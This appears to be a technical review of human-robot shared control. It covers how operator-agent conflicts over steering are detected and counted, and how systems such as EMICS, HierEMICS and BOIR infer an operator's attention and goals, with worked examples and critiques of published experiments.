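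The design has two sensible safeguards. The guidance path changes only between rounds, because a path that moved during a round might feel as if it were dodging or drifting. The path also stays at least 2.5 millimetres from any wall, so the agent cannot learn to guide the operator into one.

The drop in force partly results from how de Jonge measured conflict. The handle had no force sensor, so de Jonge used the agent's guiding force as the measure. That force depends on the distance between the two paths, which the adaptation reduces. Control activity, measured by how much people changed direction along the course, is better evidence. It was higher with the fixed centreline path than with any of the other three kinds of guidance. Completion times, errors and reported workload did not change significantly.

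The remedy depends on repetition. If an operator drives up to a hazard sign only once, the agent has no earlier rounds to learn from and would have to adapt during the conflict.

### A goal that yields during the conflict

A designer can change the agent's goal instead of the weights. *Goal Blending for Responsive Shared Autonomy in a Navigating Vehicle* describes an intelligent wheelchair that combines the person's input with the agent's when choosing the next local destination, rather than when sending motor commands. Varga and colleagues' 2026 model goes further by moving the agent's goal towards the operator's at a speed that depends on how strongly their commands conflict.

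The model measures conflict in two ways. The first is opposition, which depends on the angle θ between the two commands:

opposition = ½ · (1 − cos θ)

It is 0 if the commands point the same way, 0.5 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are opposite. Direction matters little when both commands are tiny, so the model multiplies this value by E/(E + 0.01), where E is the sum of the squared sizes of the two commands.

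The second measure is effort mismatch, the difference in size between the commands divided by their total size:

mismatch = | |u_h| − |u_r| | / (|u_h| + |u_r| + 0.01)

It is 0 if both sides push equally hard and close to 1 if only one of them is pushing. The model combines the two measures into a score s, then converts the score into a conflict index c between 0 and 1:

s = 1/(E + 0.01) + 4 · opposition + 4 · mismatch

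c = 1/(1 + e^(−s))

At every step, the agent's goal moves a fraction λ of the way towards the operator's:

λ = 0.02 · c

new agent goal = (1 − λ) · old agent goal + λ · operator's goal

Varga and colleagues tested the model by simulating a point that moves in a plane, with 40 time steps a second. A second controller played the part of the human operator. The operator's goal was at (5, 0), the agent's goal started at (5, 0.6), and each had half the control.

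When the agent's goal stayed fixed, the operator and the agent reached a standoff. The published settings imply that the point comes to rest 0.25 from the operator's goal and 0.35 from the agent's, with each side still commanding an acceleration of 1.8 against the other. When the agent yielded, its goal converged on the operator's and both commands faded toward zero.

### Testing the conflict index

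The printed formula cannot produce the index that Varga and colleagues describe. They report that the index c converges to zero in the run with yielding, once the disagreement ends. But every term in s is zero or positive, so c cannot fall below 0.5. When both commands are zero, E is zero and the first term of s reaches 100, which makes c almost exactly 1.

The first term is supposed to reduce the influence of small, noisy commands, but as printed it increases their influence. With a minus sign in front of the term, the index would be near zero at the end of the yielding run and high in the standoff. This matches the paper's description of both plots, so the printed sign is probably a misprint. The table compares the two versions.

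| Situation | Opposition | Effort mismatch | Index as printed | Index with a minus sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standoff, each side commanding 1.8 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Both commanding 1.8 in the same direction | 0.00 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Neither commanding anything | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Operator has let go, agent commanding 1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

As printed, the index is higher when nothing is happening than during the standoff. The agent would also yield at every step. Since c always lies between 0.5 and 1, λ lies between 0.01 and 0.02, so the agent closes 1% to 2% of the remaining gap each time. After seven seconds (280 steps), a gap of 0.6 shrinks to between 0.002 and 0.04 whatever the two sides do. A rule that ignored conflict and yielded at a constant rate would produce much the same convergence.

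With the minus sign, the agent stops yielding when the commands become weak. With the published settings, this would happen while the goals were still just under 0.1 apart, because the remaining disagreement produces too little force to register. But if both sides pushed equally hard in the same direction, the agent would still yield at almost half its maximum rate, even though there would be little or no conflict.

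The last row of the table shows a more serious problem for a robot with a human operator. An operator who lets go of the joystick because the agent is driving well produces an index of 0.99, slightly higher than one who is fighting the agent. The effort measure treats one-sided pushing as conflict, so it can't distinguish an operator who is satisfied with the agent's driving from one who has turned away to mark a floor plan. This problem did not arise in the test because the simulated operator never lets go.

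The model also assumes that the agent knows the operator's true goal from the start. An agent without this knowledge could detect a standoff at the hazard sign but would have no goal to yield to. Varga and colleagues made the assumption to study the yielding rule separately from goal inference, and they plan to test the approach with people and a physical system.

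## Detecting and counting conflicts

When a robot blends the operator's and the agent's commands, software can calculate a conflict index from them at every moment. A robot that switches control between the two obeys only one at a time, so researchers have to recognise a conflict from the order of the switches or from what the operator says. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin relied on switch totals and comments made after the trials. Two later teams, both testing EMICS in simulation, counted conflicts as they happened.

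### Counting by ear and by stopwatch

*A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* reports an experiment in which 13 operators said aloud when they felt there was a conflict. The experimenters also noted when they believed there was one, but the paper gives no criterion for this judgement.

Ramesh, Braun and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Evaluation of Model Predictive Mixed-Initiative Variable Autonomy Systems*, also asked operators to say "Conflict" when they had to override the agent, but their experimenter followed a rule and counted a conflict whenever the operator overrode a switch by the agent within two seconds. The time limit is meant to include operators who object to a takeover and exclude those who resume driving later for another reason. Ramesh and colleagues don't explain why they chose two seconds.

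| Average per trial with EMICS | Hierarchical framework experiment | Ramesh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts reported by operators | 9.0 | 3.9 |
| Conflicts counted by experimenters | 9.9 | 6.4 |
| All switches | 28.2 | 13.7 |
| Length of the trial | 283 s | 171 s |

The operators reported about 90% as many conflicts as the experimenters in the first experiment, but only 60% as many in the second. Because the trials differed in length, rates are easier to compare. The experimenters counted 2.1 conflicts a minute in the first experiment and 2.3 in the second, while the operators reported 1.9 and 1.4. The experiments therefore differ mainly in how often the operators reported conflicts.

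Ramesh and colleagues expected operators to forget to report some conflicts, so they had the experimenter count conflicts as well. The operators were also comparing pairs of three-dimensional objects and answering "yes" or "no" aloud, so they had to say "Conflict" between answers. Some may also have said it only once for an episode in which they lost control several times.

Similar averages don't show that operators and experimenters noticed the same events. An operator could report nine conflicts and the experimenter could note nine different ones. Neither article reports how many events appeared on both lists. The experimenters could presumably hear the operators, so the close match in the first study may partly come from experimenters writing down what they had just heard.

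### Problems with the counts

Before the first trial, Ramesh and colleagues told participants that the agent might make switches they disagreed with and that they might have to override it. Without this instruction, few people would have known what to report, but it may also have made them quicker to disagree and to press the button. The instruction was the same for both switchers, so it affects the absolute numbers more than the comparison between them.

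Neither article mentions keeping the experimenters unaware of which switcher was running. Their expectations could easily influence a count based on what they "believed" was a conflict. A two-second limit leaves less room for judgement, but the experimenter applied it by eye while also typing in the answers to the object task. A program could have applied the limit exactly, using a log of the switches.

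The published totals suggest that the experimenter may not have followed the rule strictly. Every override involves two switches, one by the agent and one by the operator, so 6.4 overrides account for 12.9 of the 13.7 switches in an average trial. That leaves less than one switch per trial for everything else, including takeovers the operator accepted and switches the operator made unprompted. This is possible, since one participant called EMICS "useless to the point that I'd rather switch manually". But the experimenter may also have counted slower overrides or spoken complaints.

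The number of conflicts also depends on how active the agent is. If operators object to the same share of takeovers, an agent that takes over half as often will cause half as many conflicts. Dividing the number of conflicts by the number of switches the agent makes helps account for this. In the hierarchical framework experiment, there were 9.9 conflicts for 11.6 switches by EMICS, or 85%, and the ratio for the rival switcher was almost the same.

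A more basic problem is that conflict for control is defined as a cycle, while the two-second rule counts single reversals. If an operator loses control three times during one 20-second inspection of a hazard sign, that is one cycle, but the rule counts it as three conflicts. Nine conflicts in a trial could be nine brief interruptions in different places or two long struggles, and these would need different fixes. Neither article reports how many reversals made up each cycle.

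### Driving as a resource

The hierarchical framework paper proposes that a robot could monitor emerging conflicts itself and adjust its behaviour. Researchers in Toulouse had been working on this for years. *Authority management in human-robot systems* (Mercier, Tessier and Dehais, 2010) treats everything a plan depends on as a resource. A resource can be physical, such as the steering or battery energy, or abstract, such as a goal or a safe distance from obstacles. The robot's software keeps a graph of which resources need which others. For example, to reach a waypoint, the robot needs the navigation task, which needs energy, a known position, the steering and a safe distance from obstacles.

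Authority over a resource is always relative to another agent, and it comes in three strengths:

- With *access*, an agent may use the resource but has to wait until the other releases it.
- With *preemptability*, it can take the resource from the other at any time.
- With a *control guarantee*, it can also be sure that the other won't take the resource away.

One side's authority over a resource limits the other's, so if the operator has a guarantee, the robot cannot preempt. When both sides have only access, they have to cooperate. When both can preempt, they can take the resource from each other indefinitely. *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems* (Tessier and Dehais, 2012) describes this as inefficient or even dangerous. EMICS and its operator can both preempt, except during the short pause after each switch.

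Mercier and colleagues flag a preemption conflict when a resource that cannot be shared has two users at once. They flag a second kind when a resource becomes unavailable while a plan still needs it, for example because the battery is failing or the operator has driven too close to a wall.

They find such states with a Petri net, a diagram made of places and transitions. Places hold tokens, which mark the current state. A transition can fire only if each of its input places holds a token. When it fires, it removes those tokens and puts new ones in its output places. The table shows a simplified net with three places for the steering of the Birmingham robot.

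| Event | Steering free | Agent using it | Operator using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot is parked | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent sets off for the middle of the office | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The operator takes the joystick to look at a sign | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The agent postpones its goal | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the third row, the agent's token is still there because its plan still needs the steering. Only one driver can use the steering at a time, so the designer has ruled out states where it has two tokens, and the software flags a conflict. The flag disappears once the agent postpones its goal.

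This method detects a conflict at the first takeover, even if no cycle follows, but it also flags takeovers that nobody minds. If an operator turns away to mark a floor plan without formally giving up the steering, a helpful takeover by the agent would produce the same two tokens as an unwelcome one.

### Conflicts that a takeover leaves behind

Petri nets can also reveal conflicts that appear only after a transfer of control. Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais, in *What the heck is it doing?*, describe a test flight in July 2011 of an unmanned helicopter belonging to Onera, the French aerospace laboratory. The helicopter was flying to the first of three waypoints when rain began, and the safety pilot took manual control. While trying to land, the pilot happened to fly over the first waypoint, so the software moved on to the second phase of the plan. When the rain stopped, the pilot switched the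 autopilot back on and the helicopter headed for the second waypoint. The crew had expected it to resume the first phase and began to panic.

In the Petri net, one token marks the phase in the software and another the phase in the crew's procedure. The crew's token can move to phase two only if the autopilot is on when the message arrives that the helicopter has reached the first waypoint. The message came during manual flight and will not come again, so this transition is "dead". A program can search a design for dead transitions, which is much easier than listing every way a crew might misunderstand the machine.

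Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014), in *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, used this method to find three potential conflicts in an autopilot they had designed. They then exposed ten pilots to all three in a flight simulator. They recorded whether each conflict occurred, whether the pilot noticed and resolved it, and how long the pilot took to do something useful.

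| What the autopilot did | Pilots who faced the conflict | Pilots who resolved it |
|---|---|---|
| Climbed to avoid overspeed, towards another aircraft, after the pilot had levelled off | 9 | 1 |
| Disconnected itself just before the target altitude | 10 | 7 |
| Levelled off during a descent | 9 | 1 |

The pilots had practised recovering from all three situations during an hour of training. Most noticed nothing in the first situation, while eight of the nine noticed the third but few knew what to do. Counting the conflicts would not have shown that these two differed in seriousness and cause. Pizziol and colleagues cannot guarantee that the method finds every conflict. They regard detection during a flight as a separate problem, because the software would have to estimate which messages the pilot has taken in.

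### Operators who would not let the robot go home

The same researchers also studied an override cycle with a real robot. In *Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions* (Dehais, Causse and colleagues, 2012), 13 people in a closed room remotely drove a ground robot outdoors. They had to bring it within 1.5 metres of a metal target to read the words on each side. During this task, the experimenter triggered a low-battery warning and the robot started to drive back to base. The battery icon turned orange, the control mode flashed "Supervised" and the mission display changed to "Back to base". The operators had learned in training to let the robot return at once when this happened.

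Nine of the 13 operators kept trying to read the target. Moving the joystick gave them control, but the robot rolled away again when they released it, so they kept taking over. Dehais and colleagues call this "oscillating" behaviour, in which the operator and the system each try to override the other. This cycle can occur without an error threshold, because the robot resumes its own plan whenever the operator lets go.

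Afterwards, the nine said they had noticed neither the low battery nor the other changes on the screen. During the conflict they spent 95% of their viewing time on the camera image, compared with 82% for the four who let the robot go. Their heart rates were 17 beats a minute above resting, against 3 for the other four.

Mercier and colleagues report individual results for 14 operators, ten of whom persisted. Seven of these ten had looked at one or more of the alerts. Two had looked at both the new mode and the "Return to base" notice, but still did not understand what was happening after 50 seconds. Eye tracking can therefore show that an operator has missed a warning, but not whether they understood one they looked at. These results also weaken the case for relying on announcements like those of EMICS, although EMICS adds an alarm and a voice, while the Toulouse robot used only visual alerts.

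### Taking the picture away

An operator staring at the camera image is unlikely to notice another warning elsewhere on the screen. Dehais, Causse and Tremblay (2011), in *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, therefore tried removing the image for one second. A message explaining the robot's behaviour then took its place for three seconds. The image returned with the message on top of it for another three seconds. The robot stood still throughout.

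With the usual alerts, 4 of 12 operators let the robot return to base, compared with 10 of 11 with the changed display. The eleventh also understood the problem but thought there was enough power left to finish. The groups were small, but a difference this large would arise by chance only about once in a hundred experiments. Nine of the 11 operators with the changed display looked at another part of the screen within a second of losing the image.

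The design does not show which part of the change worked. The change removed the image, put an explanation exactly where the operators were looking and stopped the robot, so they had no movement to fight. A message over the live image, or stopping the robot alone, might have worked equally well.

The results of these experiments are also probably not independent. The published counts of operators who persisted with the usual alerts are 10 of 14, 9 of 13 and 8 of 12, so four let the robot go in each case. The average ages in the two articles by Dehais and colleagues also fit a single group with one 23-year-old removed. Mercier and colleagues present the changed display as a second experiment, but the 2011 article describes random assignment to two groups. If the groups took part at different times, other differences between them may explain some of the effect.

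The experimenters changed the display at the moment of the battery failure, so they did not test whether software could detect the conflict. Tessier and Dehais describe a first step towards detection, which combines gaze and heart rate into an alert level, and show results for two operators. The level rose to high and stayed there for the operator who never understood the conflict. It also rose to high for the operator who did understand, but during manual driving, before the conflict began. The alert level seems to measure concentration, which operators also need when nothing is wrong.

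### An illustrative detector

A much simpler detector could use only the log of switches. The detector and log below are both illustrations. The detector counts a reversal when the operator undoes a switch by the agent within two seconds, and it flags an override cycle when two reversals occur within 15 seconds.

| Time (s) | Switch | Operator's delay (s) | Reversals in the last 15 s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
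| 20.0 | Agent takes over | | 0 | |
| 21.0 | Operator takes control back | 1.0 | 1 | |
| 26.4 | Agent takes over | | 1 | |
| 27.4 | Operator takes control back | 1.0 | 2 | cycle flagged |
| 60.0 | Agent takes over | | 0 | |
| 63.0 | Operator takes control back | 3.0 | 0 | |
| 68.4 | Agent takes over | | 0 | |
| 71.4 | Operator takes control back | 3.0 | 0 | conflict missed |
| 102.2 | Agent takes over | | 0 | |
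| 103.7 | Operator takes control back | 1.5 | 1 | |
| 111.2 | Agent takes over | | 1 | |
| 112.7 | Operator takes control back | 1.5 | 2 | false alarm |

In the first four rows, the operator is reading a hazard sign and objects to both takeovers, so the flag is correct. In the next four, the operator is at another sign but waits each time to see where the agent is going. This is also an override cycle, but the detector doesn't count it because the operator takes three seconds to respond.

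In the last four rows, the operator stops twice in a corridor to write a short note. Each time, the agent takes over and drives in the right direction, and the operator resumes driving as soon as they finish the note. The detector flags a cycle even though nobody has objected to anything.

Raising the limit from two seconds to four would catch the missed conflict, but it would also count more cases where the operator was simply ready to drive again. The operator's next movement would be a better clue. After an unwelcome takeover, operators usually have to drive back to where they were, while the operator in the corridor keeps going in the same direction.

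The 15-second window has to be longer than the interval between takeovers. With the EMICS timings assumed earlier, a cycle repeats every 6.4 seconds, which fits within the window. If a designer lengthened the pause after each switch to 15 seconds, the interval would grow to 18.2 seconds and the detector would never flag anything.

Even when the detector correctly flags a conflict, two unwanted takeovers have already happened. It could prevent only the last of three takeovers in a 20-second inspection but eight of ten in a one-minute inspection, so it is most useful in long conflicts.

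### What to do after a flag

The simplest response is for the agent to stop taking over until the operator sets a new goal or leaves the area. This would end the cycle at the sign, but after the false alarm in the corridor, it could leave the robot idle while the operator draws the next floor plan.

A question would do less harm if the flag is wrong. The agent could use the synthetic voice to ask whether the middle of the office is still the goal, and the answer would give it the information it lacks. Pizziol and colleagues propose two general remedies for changes that one side makes without the other's knowledge. The two sides can make the decision together, or one can inform the other. They consider informing a person less reliable, because the person may miss or misread the message.

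Mercier and colleagues propose that the robot first look for a plan that keeps both goals without changing anyone's authority. At the hazard sign, the agent could wait for the operator to finish and then drive to the middle of the office. If there is no such plan, the software may change who has authority over a resource, for example by temporarily giving the robot the right to take the steering from an operator who is too close to an obstacle. The robot gives up a goal only if that fails too.

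The agent could also reduce its help rather than withdraw it entirely. Chiou and colleagues suggest adding a shared-control level to EMICS for when the operator needs some assistance but not a full takeover. It would be reasonable to try this when a cycle is flagged, although the operator might then have to steer against the agent.

Removing the camera image at the sign would be a bad choice because the operator is using the image to read the lettering. Dehais and colleagues would reserve this measure for serious danger, after ordinary alerts have failed, and only with a reliable analysis of the situation. The robot was right to go home in Toulouse and the operator was right to stay in Birmingham, but both conflicts would leave the same pattern of reversals in a log. The software would need other information to tell them apart, such as the battery level or the operator's goal.

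## Inferring the operator's attention and goal before taking control

HierEMICS, the successor to EMICS, adds two inputs, whether the operator is facing the screen and which goal they are probably driving towards, and checks both before the robot's progress. Chiou and colleagues had proposed such inputs after the search of the Birmingham building, and *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* describes how HierEMICS combines them. In a simulated search, operators had about half as many conflicts with HierEMICS as with EMICS.

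### Head pose as a sign of availability

Cognitive availability means the operator is free to concentrate on driving. HierEMICS estimates it with a webcam, using a method that Petousakis, Chiou and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Human operator cognitive availability aware Mixed-Initiative control*. A neural network called Deepgaze estimates how far the operator's head is turned left or right. The software smooths this angle with a moving average, as EMICS does with the error, so a quick glance aside has little effect. A pilot experiment supplied the angles that count as facing the screen or facing away.

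Petousakis and colleagues tracked the operator's head because they wanted a method that works with an ordinary camera. An eye tracker would be more precise, but a turn of the head is a more pronounced signal than an eye movement.

Eight people tested the method by driving a simulated robot between waypoints and counting the cardboard boxes there. Each drove once with EMICS and once with a version that also used head pose. During each trial, the operator also had to compare pairs of three-dimensional objects, and for part of that time artificial noise disrupted the robot's sensors. The noise made the agent drive badly, so EMICS handed control to the operator, who was busy comparing objects. Some operators said this frustrated them. The version that used head pose left the agent driving.

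This helped in one situation but barely affected the averages. With head pose, operators gave 8.5 correct answers instead of 7.6, and control changed 5.5 times per trial instead of 6.4. Completion times were almost identical. None of the differences was statistically significant, which is unsurprising with eight people and only one such overlap per trial.

### Inferring the goal from the robot's movement

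HierEMICS uses Bayesian Operator Intent Recognition (BOIR) to infer where the operator is going. Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues (2021) describe it in *A Bayesian-Based Approach to Human Operator Intent Recognition*. BOIR starts with a list of possible goals, gives each a probability and updates the probabilities as the robot moves.

For each goal, it measures φ, the angle between the robot's heading and the direction of the goal, and l, the length of the route a planner would take to get there. The route length accounts for walls, so a goal in the next room doesn't count as close if the route to it is long.

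Each update has two steps. BOIR first allows for a change of mind: it assumes an 80% chance that the operator still has the same goal and divides the other 20% equally among the remaining goals. It then multiplies each goal's predicted probability by two factors that show how well the goal fits the robot's heading and position:

new probability ∝ e^(−φ/0.6) · e^(−l/0.4) · predicted probability

Both measurements are on a scale from 0 to 1, and BOIR rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The goal with the highest probability is the inferred intent.

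Unlike an ordinary weight, a smaller constant gives its factor more influence, because the factor shrinks faster. Route length (constant 0.4) therefore has more influence than the angle (constant 0.6). At the top of the scale, the route factor is 0.08 and the angle factor is 0.19.

### An example with two goals

Suppose the operator has two possible goals in an office, the middle of the room and a hazard sign near a side wall. The operator has been driving towards the middle, so BOIR assigns it a probability of 0.90 and the sign 0.10. The operator now turns towards the sign, which is 1 metre away and 18 degrees off the robot's heading, while the middle is 2 metres away and 90 degrees off.

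If the scales run up to 180 degrees and 10 metres, which is an assumption for this example, the combined factors are

sign: e^(−0.1/0.6) · e^(−0.1/0.4) = 0.659

middle: e^(−0.5/0.6) · e^(−0.2/0.4) = 0.264

The operator may have changed their mind, so the sign's probability rises to 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.26 and the middle's falls to 0.74. Multiplying these by the factors gives 0.171 for the sign and 0.195 for the middle, so the sign's new probability is 0.171/(0.171 + 0.195), or 0.47. The table continues the calculation with the same measurements.

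| Update | Sign's probability before | After allowing for a change of mind | After using angle and route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

The sign becomes the most probable goal at the second update. Without the allowance for a change of mind, this would take three updates. The allowance also limits the probability BOIR can give a goal. If the measurements stayed the same, the sign's probability would level off at about 0.86.

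### How often the inference is right

Four experienced operators tested BOIR in simulation, driving each of four scenarios five times. BOIR identified the correct goal 94% of the time when the operator had a single goal behind obstacles, and 85% of the time when the operator changed destination midway. Accuracy fell to 68% when operators visited three goals in sequence, and to 65% when they drove between goals picked at random from five.

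Panagopoulos and colleagues trace many of the errors to goals that lie roughly in line. In the three-goal scenario, for example, the robot started facing the second goal, and the routes to the first two were about equally long. A hazard sign directly beyond the middle of an office would cause the same problem. Both goals would be straight ahead and the middle would be closer, so BOIR would favour the middle until the robot had driven past it.

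Operators could also tell BOIR their goal by clicking on the map. A click gives the goal a probability of 0.95, which falls steadily to 0.35 over ten seconds. Clicks raised accuracy from 68% to 91% in the three-goal scenario and from 65% to 96% in the five-goal one. But an operator who has just taken the joystick to look at something may not stop to click, and HierEMICS is meant to work without clicks.

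### Seven rules in order of priority

HierEMICS ranks its rules by how serious a failure would be. Safety comes first, so operators can drive only while facing the screen. Avoiding conflicts comes next, and the three original EMICS rules come last.

| Rank | Condition | Change the level of autonomy? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The operator is unavailable and the agent is driving | No |
| 2 | The operator is unavailable but driving, and the robot is moving | Yes |
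| 3 | The operator is unavailable but driving, and is not exploring | Yes |
| 4 | The operator is driving and exploring | No |
| 5 | The error is small or medium | No |
| 6 | The error is large and the robot is not reversing | Yes |
| 7 | The error is large and the robot is reversing | No |

HierEMICS follows only the first rule that applies. "Driving" means the robot is in teleoperation, even if nobody is touching the joystick. "Exploring" means the operator is engaged with a meaningful goal, which the software infers from the operator's commands, the output of BOIR and a map of the area. The paper doesn't give an exact test for exploring.

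When an operator stops at a hazard sign and reads it on the screen, rules 1 to 3 don't apply because the operator is available. If BOIR has identified the sign as the goal, rule 4 applies and the operator keeps control. HierEMICS then never reaches rule 6, the rule that makes EMICS take over. With the timings assumed in the earlier example, EMICS would take over three times during a 20-second inspection, while HierEMICS wouldn't take over at all.

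A problem could still arise when the inspection ends. The robot has been standing still, so the smoothed error has risen close to its maximum. If the operator drives off and is no longer classed as exploring before the error has fallen, rule 6 applies and the agent can take over at once. Resetting the error when exploration ends would prevent this, but the paper doesn't mention a reset.

The next table applies the rules to other situations. In the two corner cases, the operator is facing the screen and is not exploring.

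| Situation | Deciding rule | Who drives next |
|---|---|---|
| The operator has stopped in a corridor and turned to a floor plan | 3 | Agent |
| The operator pushes the joystick forward while looking at another task | 2 | Agent |
| The agent slows down while the operator is marking a floor plan | 1 | Agent |
| The operator has stopped at a sign and turned away to make a note | 4 | Operator |
| The operator is backing out of a corner | 7 | Operator |
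| The operator has stopped in the corner before pulling forward | 6 | Agent |

The second case is the reckless driving that EMICS cannot detect. Rule 2 can detect it because the rule doesn't depend on the error. Rule 3 doesn't depend on the error either, so HierEMICS may also take over a neglected robot sooner than EMICS would.

The last case shows that an operator manoeuvring between goals has little more protection than before. Rule 2 could also cause new conflicts. Because it ranks above rule 4, an operator who turns to speak to a colleague while edging the robot around a sign can lose control in the middle of an inspection.

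### Fewer conflicts and fewer collisions

Thirteen people tested HierEMICS against EMICS in a simulated disaster site. Everyone drove the course once with each switcher, in an order that varied from person to person. They had to find three points of interest in one area and two in another, and during part of the trial they also had to compare three-dimensional objects.

| Average per trial | EMICS | HierEMICS | Statistically significant? |
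|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts noted by experimenters | 9.9 | 4.8 | Yes |
| Conflicts reported by operators | 9.0 | 3.9 | Yes |
| Switches by the agent | 11.6 | 5.5 | Yes |
| All switches | 28.2 | 16.4 | Yes |
| Collisions | 1.23 | 0.23 | Yes, despite a misprint |
| Completion time | 283 s | 272 s | No |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 43.7 | 40.0 | No |

The misprint is in the collision result, which the paper calls significant but prints with p = 0.23. The test statistic, Z = −2.266, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.023, so the printed value is probably missing a zero after the decimal point.

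The switch totals support the conflict counts. Excluding the agent's switches, operators made 16.5 switches per trial with EMICS and 10.8 with HierEMICS. If each conflict noted by the experimenters involved one button press, operators made 6.6 switches for other reasons with EMICS and 6.1 with HierEMICS, so about nine tenths of the drop came from operators having to override the agent less often.

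Eight of the 13 operators hit something with EMICS, and only three did with HierEMICS, once each. That is a large drop for such a small experiment. The hierarchical framework paper attributes it to the reduction in conflicts, because the agent had kept taking control while operators were trying to avoid obstacles in tight spaces. Several operators who crashed gave the same explanation.

Rule 2 offers another explanation, because under it HierEMICS takes control from anyone who drives while facing another task. Driving this way caused most teleoperation collisions in the first maze experiment, so the rule could prevent collisions even if no conflict ever occurred. The experiment added head pose and goal inference together, so it can't show how much each contributed. In the earlier test of head pose alone, the agent's switches fell only from 2 to 1.75 per trial. This suggests that goal inference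 did more to reduce takeovers, but the evidence is weak because the two experiments used different courses and operators.

### Were the remaining takeovers any better?

The experimenters noted 85 conflicts for every 100 agent switches with EMICS, and 86 with HierEMICS. The agent apparently intervened half as often with HierEMICS, but operators contested about the same proportion of its interventions.

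This is surprising because the new rules were supposed to prevent unwanted takeovers and keep useful ones, which would have lowered the contested share. Instead, uncontested interventions also fell by about half, from 1.7 to 0.8 per trial. One possible reason is that the decision still follows the old rule 6 whenever the operator is available and not exploring, and operators may object to it then as much as they did before. Another is that the agent sometimes took control under rules 2 and 3 when operators had turned away for only a moment. The paper doesn't report which rule caused each conflict.

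A ratio of two averages is weak evidence, however. If one operator contests all 10 of the takeovers they experience and another accepts both of theirs, together they contest 10 out of 12, or 83%, although the average share for the two people is 50%. A few operators who triggered many takeovers could similarly dominate the published figures. The experimenters may also have counted conflicts that didn't correspond to exactly one agent switch. The share is 69% instead of 77% when calculated from the operators' own reports. Matching each conflict to the switch that caused it would show what share of takeovers the operators contested.

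### A hazard sign that is not on the list

BOIR can infer only goals that someone has listed beforehand. Panagopoulos and colleagues suggest that a drone could map the points of interest before the robot goes in. But search robots are often sent to find victims, leaks or hazards that nobody has marked yet.

The probabilities of the listed goals always add up to 1, so BOIR selects one of them even when the operator is heading somewhere else. For example, if the list contains only the middles of the offices and the operator notices a leaking pipe in the corridor, BOIR will still select an office. If HierEMICS therefore classifies the operator as not exploring, rule 6 applies at the pipe and the override cycle can start again. If the pipe is close to a listed goal, rule 4 might happen to protect the operator.

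Belsare and colleagues avoid the need for a fixed list of goals by finding possible goals with a camera on the wrist of a robot arm. One program counts the objects in view, another groups the depth readings into that many clusters, and the centre of each cluster becomes a possible goal. In a study with 18 people, this worked about as well as a version that was given the possible goals beforehand. When the fixed list had wrong or missing goals, that version hindered and frustrated people. The method suits objects on a table better than a search of a building, where the operator might want to inspect a stain on the wall or look around a corner.

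### Facing the screen without paying attention

Head pose shows which way the operator is facing, but not whether they are watching the camera image or reading the map beside it, let alone whether they have understood what they see. The Toulouse operators who kept overriding the returning robot were staring at the camera image, so HierEMICS would have classified them as available.

The webcam method can make the opposite error in a control room with several screens. It may class an operator as unavailable when they turn to a second monitor to check the robot's arm, even though they are still working on the robot. In the experiments, operators who looked away from the robot's screen were usually doing the other task, so looking away was a more reliable sign of unavailability than it would be in the field.

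The hierarchical framework paper also lists as a limitation that its participants came from a university and differed widely in skill, whereas robot teams usually use trained operators. Trained operators might gain less from HierEMICS, since the experienced driver in the learning-effects study never gave EMICS a reason to take over. They might also stop for deliberate inspections more often than students do, so rule 4 would matter more to them.

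### Detecting a change of goal within half a second

BOIR uses the same 20% chance that the operator has changed their mind at every update, whether the robot is driving straight or has just turned around. *GUIDER 2.0* (Contreras, Chiou and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network to estimate when a change has happened, based on the last three seconds of the robot's motion and, for navigation, the nearby part of the map. When the network detects signs of a change, the software discounts older evidence and gives the latest movement more weight. If the most probable goal no longer fits that movement, its probability drops further.

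Contreras and colleagues warn that an estimator biased toward an unchanged goal can get stuck on the first target, and that one too quick to detect changes can make the agent's assistance oscillate between two targets when the operator's motion is ambiguous.

GUIDER 2.0 generates possible destinations from the map as the robot drives, so it doesn't need a list of places to visit. To train it, Contreras and colleagues simulated 100,000 journeys by a mobile robot and 75,000 movements by a robot arm. At each change of goal, a language model picked a new target from the options the simulator allowed and generated a reason for the choice.

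In tests on simulated data, the network detected 96.9% of changes in destination and 99.1% of changes in the object to grasp within half a second. The full system identified the final destination correctly in all 100 trials of an existing simulated data set. On 20 recordings of a real robot arm, it settled on the right target an average of 1.73 seconds earlier than the previous version.

EMICS takes control at the hazard sign after about two seconds, so half a second would be early enough to prevent that takeover. But the simulated events for the mobile robot were all changes of destination or approach, and none was a stop to look at something on the way. The tests also used existing data, so no agent took control and there were no overrides to count.

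### Adding the operator's gaze

An AI agent can infer little from movement when the operator has parked the robot, but the operator's gaze may still show what they are interested in. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (Genua, Tabasso and colleagues, 2026) combines gaze with joystick commands to infer which of six objects an operator wants a robot arm to pick up. An eye tracker on the monitor records where the operator looks, and the software ignores rapid eye movements between points.

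The agent's share of control depends on how uncertain the inference is. Genua and colleagues measure uncertainty with normalized entropy:

H = −Σ b_i · log b_i / log n

where b_i is the probability of goal i and n is the number of goals. H is 1 if all six objects are equally likely and 0 if one of them is certain. If one object has a probability of 0.90 and the other five have 0.02 each, H is 0.27. The controller then gives the operator's command a weight of 0.27 and the inferred goals a weight of 0.73.

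Twenty people tried this system and two others that relied on the distance to the objects. With this system, they picked up an object in 4.4 seconds on average, compared with 11.2 and 24.7 seconds with the others, and moved the joystick at least 60% less. They rated their feeling of control at 5.65 out of 7, compared with 5.80 for the higher-rated alternative, but the difference was not significant.

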